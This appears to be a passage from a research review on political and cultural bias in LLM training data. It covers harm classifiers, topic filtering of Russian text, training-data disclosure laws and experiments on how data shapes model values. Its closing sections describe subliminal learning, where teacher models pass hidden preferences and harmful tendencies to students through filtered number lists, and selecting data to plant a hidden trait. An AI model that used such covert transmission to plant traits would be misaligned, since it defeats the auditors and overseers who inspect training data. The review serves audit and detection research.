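### Separating harmful intent from discussion of harm

A word list treats a suicide-prevention leaflet and a page encouraging suicide alike if both contain the same word. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate such pages with three labels. "Toxic" pages promote or cause harm, "topical" pages report, study or discuss it, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. The labels apply to five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For example, clinical guidance on eating disorders is topical, while a page that promotes anorexia is toxic.

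The team wrote instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. For toxic pages, precision was 87% and recall was 79%. They then labelled a million pages from each of three sources:

| Source | Toxic | Topical | Topical pages per toxic page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 |

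A filter that removes a whole subject discards pages that discuss it along with pages that promote it. In FineWeb, 3.5% of pages discuss hate and violence and 0.3% promote them, so filtering out the subject would discard about 12 pages of discussion for every page of promotion.

Mendu and colleagues trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on the GPT-4o labels so that the method would be cheap enough to run on a whole corpus. HarmFormer works well on sexual content, with 92% precision and 88% recall. Precision falls to 59% and recall to 44% for hate and violence, and they are 64% and 57% for ideological harm. Most false alarms are pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, as a history book does when it quotes propaganda.

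Precision would probably be lower still on an ordinary corpus, because the test set contained a larger share of harmful pages than the web does. Identifying "ideological harm" also takes more judgement than identifying "sexual content", since the category includes misinformation and political radicalisation, and people disagree about which opinions belong there. The technique therefore works best on the least politically disputed categories. The study covers only English, and the team acknowledges that its categories ignore culture-specific sensitivities.

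### TildeOpen and Russian-language text

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) filtered political text by subject. They work at Tilde, a Latvian company, and their model covers 34 European languages, including Russian. They first removed websites in any language that were on lists of disinformation sources and other unwanted sites. In the remaining Russian text, they still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

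They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding sets of words that often occur together. They discarded the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT matters, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They kept text on the same subjects in other languages.

One of several reasons Bergmanis and colleagues give is the scale of Russian propaganda. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in several languages. Later investigations found that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

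Another reason is the law. The European Union has banned the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets since March 2022, and Latvia's media regulator has blocked more websites under the same framework. Bergmanis and colleagues describe removing these sites as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That accounts for the address blocklist but not for the cut by subject, which they defend with an argument about censorship:

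1. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia.
2. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine has been a crime there, with sentences of up to 15 years. Wider restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" effectively criminalise any public departure from the state's position on LGBT rights.
3. Russian text on these subjects is therefore likely to express one state-approved view, because the law suppresses the others and not because Russians agree.
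4. A model trained on it could absorb hostility to LGBT people and justifications of the war.
5. Writers in the other languages can disagree openly, so their text does not need the same treatment.

The filter selects documents by vocabulary, regardless of the writer's position. An article defending the invasion and an exile's article condemning it both mention armies, missiles and Kyiv, so they are likely to end up in the same cluster. The same is true of an attack on gay people and a gay Russian's account of growing up, or of a book praising Stalin and a record of his victims. If Russian law suppresses dissent as severely as the developers say, the dissenting documents are rare and hard to replace. The law already drives sympathetic writing on LGBT matters out of public view, and the filter then discards much of what remains.

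The censorship argument also fits some of the removed documents poorly. It relies on laws from 2022, but the web collections include pages from earlier years, when critics faced less severe penalties. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia, and Meduza, an independent Russian news site, publishes from Latvia.

The developers could reply that the model can still learn about these subjects from 33 other languages. They could also doubt that a filter for intent would work. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 documents in the discarded clusters are state propaganda. A filter with HarmFormer's 57% recall for ideological harm would catch 456 of them and miss 344. Even if the filter kept all 200 of the other documents, propaganda would still outnumber them. Someone who thinks keeping that propaganda is worse than losing the dissent therefore has a reason to remove the whole subject.

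However, text in Latvian or German cannot replace what Russian-speaking gay people write about their own lives. The developers already had lists of addresses to remove, so a simple compromise would have been to add a list of independent Russian outlets and community sites to keep. The case for the cut is strongest for writing about the war since 2022 and much weaker for history in general and for LGBT matters.

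Bergmanis and colleagues concede that their strict filtering of Russian text may lose "societal and cultural nuances", and warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. They have not tested the model for political bias, partly because suitable tests do not exist for most of its languages. It is therefore unknown whether the filtering reduced propaganda in the model's answers, or how well the model answers a Russian speaker who asks about being gay.

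### What a filter audit needs

An audit of any filter needs the filtering rule, the developers' reasons for it, and the documents it removed. TildeOpen's developers published the first two, so outsiders can argue about the filter, but they would need the removed documents to measure its effect.

Dodge and colleagues published three versions of C4: the English pages before cleaning, the cleaned pages before the blocklist was applied, and the final corpus. Anyone can compare them to see what each stage removed. The uncleaned version takes up 2.3 terabytes, and the final one takes up 305 gigabytes. A developer who cannot store everything could keep a random sample of what each filter removed. For a blocklist of web addresses, keeping the list itself may be enough, because an auditor can look up the pages in Common Crawl.

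The rule has to include the exact words, addresses, classifiers and cut-offs. C4 kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, whereas FineWeb's cut-off was 65%. "We removed non-English pages" describes both, but the stricter cut-off probably removes more pages that mix languages. The order of the filters matters too, because each filter runs only on what the earlier ones kept. Many developers publish much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text.

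What an auditor should test depends on why the filter exists. If it exists to comply with a ban, the auditor can check its addresses against the official list. If it exists to improve test scores, the auditor can compare the model with one trained without the filter. If it exists to reduce harm, the auditor should measure both how much harmless text it removes and how much harmful text it leaves behind. Developers should not keep a rule when its original reason no longer applies. For example, a word on C4's blocklist might be embarrassing as a search suggestion but ordinary in a medical article.

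## Access to the data and disclosure laws

Outsiders need access to a training corpus to search, label or sample it, but the developers of most leading models do not publish theirs. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, eight of the 13 companies scored zero for information about their training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies cooperated by submitting reports on their own models. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among them but still scored zero on data.

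### Why developers withhold the text

Competition is one reason companies keep details of their training data private. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), compares a company's methods of selecting, cleaning and using data to a "secret recipe" developed through costly experiments.

Copyright is another reason for developers not to disclose their training data. A developer who posted a whole corpus would be distributing copies of other people's work, and even a detailed list of sources could help rightsholders sue. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to stay vague.

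Privacy and licences also limit access to training data. Elazar and colleagues found millions of email addresses and telephone numbers in open corpora, and companies hold more sensitive material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company may train on people's use of ChatGPT, depending on their settings, and that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives. OpenAI would normally have no right to republish either kind of material.

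Privacy and licences are good reasons not to publish the full text of training data, but they rarely prevent a developer from publishing summary statistics, such as the share of documents in each language. Only trade secrecy and the fear of lawsuits are reasons to withhold these statistics too.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind them. It applies to systems released since January 2022. The summary has to cover twelve topics:

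1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
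10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

Bias is not one of these topics, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The ninth comes closest, because a full answer about C4 would have disclosed the word blocklist, and a reader could then have asked whose writing it removed. However, the statute does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries when the law took effect, and Goodwin found that neither identified a specific dataset.

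The law also sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition.

### The European Union's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The Commission's AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

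The template covers post-training as well as pretraining. Developers have to name large public datasets, identify their web crawlers, and describe the languages and other general characteristics of the data. The European Commission says companies that build products on a model could use this information to judge how diverse the data is and to guard against discrimination.

The disclosure template requires little detail about the size or makeup of a training corpus. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion fall into the same range, although the second corpus is about 20 times the size of the first. The template also does not require the exact mix of sources, so a reader could learn that a corpus contains newspapers and scientific papers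 but not which supplied more of the text.

The most useful part for an auditor is a list of the top 10% of web domains the developer crawled, ranked by how much content they supplied. Small companies can list fewer. An auditor could compare this list with ratings of state media, as Li and colleagues did for FineWeb. But the developer need not say how much text came from each domain, so 20 left-leaning outlets on the list could have supplied less text than 10 right-leaning ones. The list also covers only sites crawled by the developer or on its behalf, so pages from Common Crawl need not appear.

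| Question about a corpus | AB 2013 | EU summary | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it include text from a particular state broadcaster? | Only if the developer names individual sources | Yes, if the developer crawled the site and it ranks high enough for the list | Web addresses |
| What share of its political documents lean left? | No | No | The documents, or a random sample |
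| Did a filter remove more of one dialect than another? | No | No | Documents from before and after filtering |
| Why did the developer exclude a subject? | Possibly, under the ninth topic | Only if the developer volunteers it | The developer's records |

The AI Act sets stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules require developers to check their data for possible bias but do not require them to publish what they find. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027.

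### What developers have published

For the first few months, the best-known companies largely ignored the European duty to publish training-data summaries. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could not find a summary from any leading developer, although several small open-source teams had published theirs. More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office could enforce the duty.

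The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin tracks public summaries of AI training data. It had found 39 by 7 August, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes still need one. The lab also says the AI Office is investigating compliance.

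OpenAI's September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra is typical of those from large companies. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl as a source. The template asks for web domains, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, including "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories, legal and government resources". It describes the data as multilingual with strong English coverage, but gives no percentages. It reports filtering for "quality and safety" without naming a classifier or a word list. The summary does not mention political opinions or the portrayal of social groups.

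In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The Commission's notice asks for the domains in "summarised narrative form", which may let companies argue that they complied. Most developers that used Common Crawl also didn't say which releases they used. The release matters for bias because the mix of publishers changes from one to another, as it did for state media in FineWeb.

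The lab grades each summary for transparency, meaning how clear and complete it is, and for usefulness to people who want to act on it:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Even a summary that earns a top grade may not be enough to assess the data for bias. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues could count harmful terms in the Apertus data because they had the text, and even the best possible summary would not have let them do that.

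### xAI's challenge to the California law

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, forces the company to speak, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown the law would expose trade secrets, as Weld (2026) reported in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*.

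xAI claimed that California was trying to influence what the company's models output by exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". In his answer, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge noted that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He saw nothing in the statute that tried to shape a model's outputs, unlike in laws that prescribe values for AI. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models whose data they considered politically biased, and held that consumers were entitled to do so.

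Under the legal test the judge applied, California must show that its disclosure law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers. If California accepts vague summaries, it will weaken xAI's argument that the law exposes trade secrets, but also its own argument that the law informs consumers.

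The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's lawyers argued that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from. Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, and developers must comply in the meantime.

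The outcome could affect how far any American law can go on bias. The more directly a law addresses bias, the harder it would probably be to defend. Courts apply a lenient test to some required disclosures if they are "purely factual and non-controversial". A list of sources probably comes close to that description. A requirement to report what share of documents lean left would be easier to challenge because people dispute the labels, and a requirement to declare whether a corpus is biased would force a company to take a position on a contested question.

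### Whether better descriptions would be enough

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies behind disclosure laws. The first is the assumption that the information lawmakers require will serve their goals. Shen and colleagues call the gap between the two a "specification gap". For example, a statement that a corpus contains personal information may help a consumer choose between products, but a particular person cannot learn from it whether their own data is there. Similarly, California defends its law partly as a way to trace biases but requires only general descriptions of the data.

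A legal duty to disclose training data does not guarantee that developers will report it accurately. Outsiders can test a model's answers, but this is a poor check on a description of its data, since a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it. Omissions are especially hard to detect if nobody knows which documents to look for. Even a court can struggle to establish what a developer used. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta, in a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, a number the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me". The AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the company trained on particular works.

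The third is to assume that accurate information will change what people do. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people neither understand nor use other mandatory disclosures. This is less of a problem for a bias audit, since a few researchers could interpret the data for everyone else. They would, however, need much more detail than a consumer would.

Orr objects that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not explain why developers chose them. For example, outsiders do not know how the companies' own crawlers find and prioritise pages. Earlier research suggests that crawlers' rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look like an orderly process, which makes it hard to see that the developers could have chosen differently.

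The TildeOpen filter supports Orr's argument, because its developers gave reasons that outsiders can dispute, whereas a description like "filtered for quality and safety" gives no reasons. Outsiders also need access to the data, because no statement of the C4 blocklist's purpose would have revealed its uneven effect on dialects, which Dodge and colleagues found by comparing the documents.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

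In court, xAI said AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It later argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. A company that spends months finding and cleaning a valuable source does lose something if a competitor can read about it.

The policy group Open Future replies in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that the major developers use roughly the same public data, so their lists of top domains would be nearly identical and reveal very little. This argument is persuasive for sources such as Common Crawl, but less so for filters and proportions. For instance, a rival could copy the published data mix for Olmo 3 without repeating the experiments behind it.

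Filters and proportions are commercially sensitive, but an auditor looking for embedded values also wants to know about them because they show what the developers selected for. A competitor would gain little from many other measurements, such as the percentage of sentences about Muslims that portray them negatively, or how often a filter removed each dialect. Trade secrecy therefore justifies withholding some of what an auditor would like to know, but much less than most companies withhold.

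### Access without publication

A trusted auditor could examine the full corpus on the developer's computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the results. This would avoid releasing private or copyrighted text, and the auditor could also look at what the filters removed. But other researchers could not repeat the work, so the public would have to trust the auditor's labels and choice of norm. A developer could reduce that problem by admitting several auditors with different political views.

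Regulators and courts already obtain some confidential information. The AI Office's new powers include access to models, although *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office will probably deal with issues such as safety and security first. Copyright plaintiffs can obtain information about training data through the courts, but they look for their own works rather than bias. There appears to be no published bias audit of a leading closed corpus by an outsider with full access.

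A developer could also answer queries about the corpus without releasing the text. In the simplest version, an outsider submits a document and learns whether it is in the corpus. The European Commission recommends a voluntary scheme of this kind, in which copyright holders could ask whether a developer had scraped their works from particular websites. Counts of words and phrases would be more useful for auditing bias. Infini-gram already provides them for open corpora, and a company could offer the same service for a closed one. But an auditor who saw only totals could not tell whether "black" referred to a person or a colour. It would be better to let auditors submit a classifier, receive the totals, and read a few of the labelled documents in confidence to estimate the classifier's errors.

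A query system also answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. Researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could look inside it, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*

Published samples would allow more open-ended reading. If a developer released a random sample of 500,000 documents, outsiders could measure any common property accurately. The developer would have to remove personal details and text it had no right to share, which would make the sample less representative. The sample would also reveal the approximate mix of sources, which many companies consider secret. NVIDIA and others have released parts of their training data, but the data a company chooses to release is not a random sample of everything it used.

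Outsiders would also need some assurance that the company had not removed embarrassing documents before releasing the sample. Shen and colleagues describe a partial check, which compares the probability a model assigns to the released text with the probability it assigns to text it never trained on. This can help confirm that the released documents were in the training data, but it cannot show what the company left out of the sample.

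## Whether values in the data become values in the model

A slant in a corpus matters to users only if models tend to take on the values of their training text. Ceron and colleagues found correlations between data and models, but the corpora they compared were too similar to establish whether this happens. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the training data and check whether the model's answers change too.

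### State-scripted news in a Chinese corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined such an experiment with studies of existing corpora and commercial models. The team began with two collections of Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected, which they call "state-coordinated media". One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

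They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared so many five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That percentage is also eight times the share of state media that Li and colleagues found by web address in the Chinese part of FineWeb-2, although that is a different corpus.

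The match rate varied widely by subject. Documents that mentioned soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate of 1.64%, but the rate for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. An auditor who reported only the overall rate would greatly understate how much of the political text came from the state.

The training data of commercial models is closed, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that it included state-coordinated media. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of such media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state's wording was therefore probably in their training data.

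### Adding scripted news to a model's training

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on news from state-controlled media that covered similar topics in the same years but did not follow a government script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three versions then went through the same post-training in English.

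Each version answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version that had received no extra Chinese text, and judged which was more favourable to the government. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

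An answer that criticised the government slightly less would also count as more favourable, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of the answers praised the government. Some of the changes were large, however. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After being trained on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country, which did not happen when it was trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages instead.

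The gap between scripted and unscripted news is especially relevant to auditors because both sets came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so a classifier that labelled documents by subject or publisher could not have told them apart. The slant also remained after later training, although the English post-training was not designed to correct it.

The figure of 6,400 articles is harder to apply to other models. It is far smaller than the 3.1 million matches in CulturaX, but Llama 2 had few other Chinese sources in its training data. The articles also came near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. For this reason, Waight and colleagues treat the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, since they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. They replicated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

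### Comparing answers across languages

The scripted news had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, and smaller effects in languages such as Japanese that share some Chinese characters. If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide their original language. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

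The team then turned to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that text in the language comes largely from that country's media. They asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country, in the national language and in English, and had a language model judge the answers. The less press freedom a country had, the more the national-language answers tended to favour its government over the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The pattern also held when the team compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it was specific to questions about the country itself.

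This result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues stress. People in countries with little press freedom may write favourably about their governments out of conviction or fear, without copying any state script. Developers may have done less post-training in some of these languages, and censorship may have kept critical articles offline.

The team argues that no single study is decisive but that state control of the media best explains the combined results. The case is strongest for China, where they found text from state-controlled media in a corpus, changed a model by adding it, and observed the expected difference in commercial models. For the 37 other countries, they have only the evidence from commercial models. Even for China, pretraining text is not the only influence. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer is directly regulated by China, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's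 on 99% of the questions.

### Opinion mixtures in post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data much more precisely. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. For political party, they had 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, and they made similar sets for education and religion. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways each and built eleven datasets from them, across which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

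They then trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five training paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. One path ended there. Two added either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards the better of several answers the model generates. The last two used both DPO and GRPO, in different orders.

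To measure a model's leaning, Liu and colleagues counted the answers that matched each group's majority:

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

A model amplifies the imbalance in its training data if it favors the majority side more often than the data does. For example, if 60% of the training answers were Democratic and the model sided with Democrats 75% of the time, the amplification would be 15 percentage points.

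All the models amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions in the training data. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the possible answers, so it did not happen only because a model gives its single most probable answer, which could turn a 60% preference into a nearly constant one. It also remained when they mixed in general tasks to dilute the opinions. But when the models reasoned before answering, their leaning stayed close to the mixture in the data.

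On questions the data had not covered, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly. Most of the change came as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and further increases made little difference. An auditor who found that 70% of the opinions in a dataset were Democratic would therefore predict much the same behaviour on new questions as one who found 95%.

The training method also affected the result. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least, while SFT alone and paths that ended in DPO amplified it more. The methods differed more when the team tried to remove a preference a model already had. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every model back to neutral. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and strongly partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some models, no mixture worked on the paths that included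 GRPO. An auditor who examined only the last dataset could therefore find it perfectly balanced even though the model was still strongly partisan.

These experiments probably overstate how closely ordinary data determines a model's opinions, because their training examples directly answered the kind of question used in the test. By contrast, nearly all of Olmo 3's example answers were politically neutral, and few would have resembled survey answers. Ordinary post-training is therefore more likely to reproduce the direction of an imbalance than the exact amount of amplification.

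### Passing on opinions through arithmetic

Liu and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. They chose pairs of teachers with opposite leanings, such as one closer to Democrats and the other to Republicans. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, which cover working out what a pronoun refers to, general knowledge, and school mathematics. The team then trained smaller student models on the answers and gave those models the opinion survey.

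The students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every training path, test, demographic attribute and student model, although the size of the difference varied. Some of the general-knowledge questions concern morality or politics, so those answers may have revealed the teacher's opinions. That explanation is much less plausible for the mathematics problems. An auditor could read every mathematics answer, correctly report that none expressed a political opinion, and still fail to predict the student's leaning.

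### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a more extreme case in *Subliminal Learning*, later published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers in the right format. A student model trained on the remaining lists named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before the training.

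The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher produced code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Teachers that tended to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency. Cloud and colleagues searched the data for signs of the traits by reading many examples and using language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found any.

The effect occurs only when the teacher and student come from the same base model or closely related ones. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. The lists therefore seem to contain patterns specific to a particular network.

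Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version of the reasoning for a simple network. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be a matrix that records how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. Training the student to close that gap moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

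Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|².

A square cannot be negative, so a small step of training never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from a different model, its J is different and the argument does not apply. The theorem also does not show how much of any trait the student will pick up.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) in roughly one direction. Training on the teacher's lists shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the team reversed this shift in the student, more than half of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the trait does not pass between them. The researchers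 also tried to make the model prefer each of 16 animals by adding such a shift directly. This failed for four animals, and preferences for those four were not learned subliminally either.

### Whether the effect depends on one training method

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from a particular shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, LoRA replaces it with

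W + (α ÷ *r*) × BA,

where B and A are much smaller tables, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the parameters.

They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. This table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal, at rank 32:

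| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest figure. Changing a sentence unrelated to wolves could therefore almost eliminate the preference.

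In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University replied in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its parameters trained.

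With 500,000 different lists, however, the student whose parameters were all trained also strongly preferred cats. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few thousand lists, but that with many more it is simpler to learn the preference that helped to produce them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports some transfer with full training, where students generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did.

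The reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA. It does not answer the point about system prompts, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt used in training. The effect is therefore real but hard to predict from the data alone. The same 25,800 lists can be almost harmless or strongly biasing, depending on how a developer uses them. Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit of model-generated data should consider the training method.

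LoRA matters less for the other experiments in this section. Waight and colleagues used it in their scripted news experiment and ran similar tests at two ranks, but Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they trained all of a model's parameters.

### Hidden preferences in readable text

Most training data consists of sentences rather than lists of numbers, and an auditor may be able to find more in sentences. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. Filters removed every answer that referred to the country, yet student models still picked up the preference, including some with a different base model from the teacher's. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often identify them.

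Removing a name is a weak safeguard. Madl excluded a company's name from what a student model learned to imitate, but the student's average probability of producing the name still rose to 40%. The student had learned to favour words that the network represents similarly to the name, which also made the name more likely.

A model can also pick up a preference from the choice of documents, even if no biased teacher wrote any of them. In logit-linear selection, researchers start with an ordinary collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They score each pair of answers by how much a hidden instruction, such as to love owls, increases a model's preference for the better answer. They then train a student model on only the highest-scoring pairs. The student mentions owls more often after training, even if people wrote every answer for unrelated reasons.

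*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that these selected pairs, unlike the lists of numbers, can influence students from other model families. It also offers a possible detection method, SALVE, which searches for instructions that reflect what the data would teach. SALVE recovered the hidden trait from the selected pairs. An auditor could use such a method on a whole dataset when reading individual documents reveals nothing.

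### Tracing behaviour back to documents

An auditor can also start with a model's behaviour and look for the documents responsible. OLMoTrace does this by matching wording, whereas training-data attribution is meant to measure cause and effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a document's influence as how much a given behaviour would change if the document had more or less weight in training.

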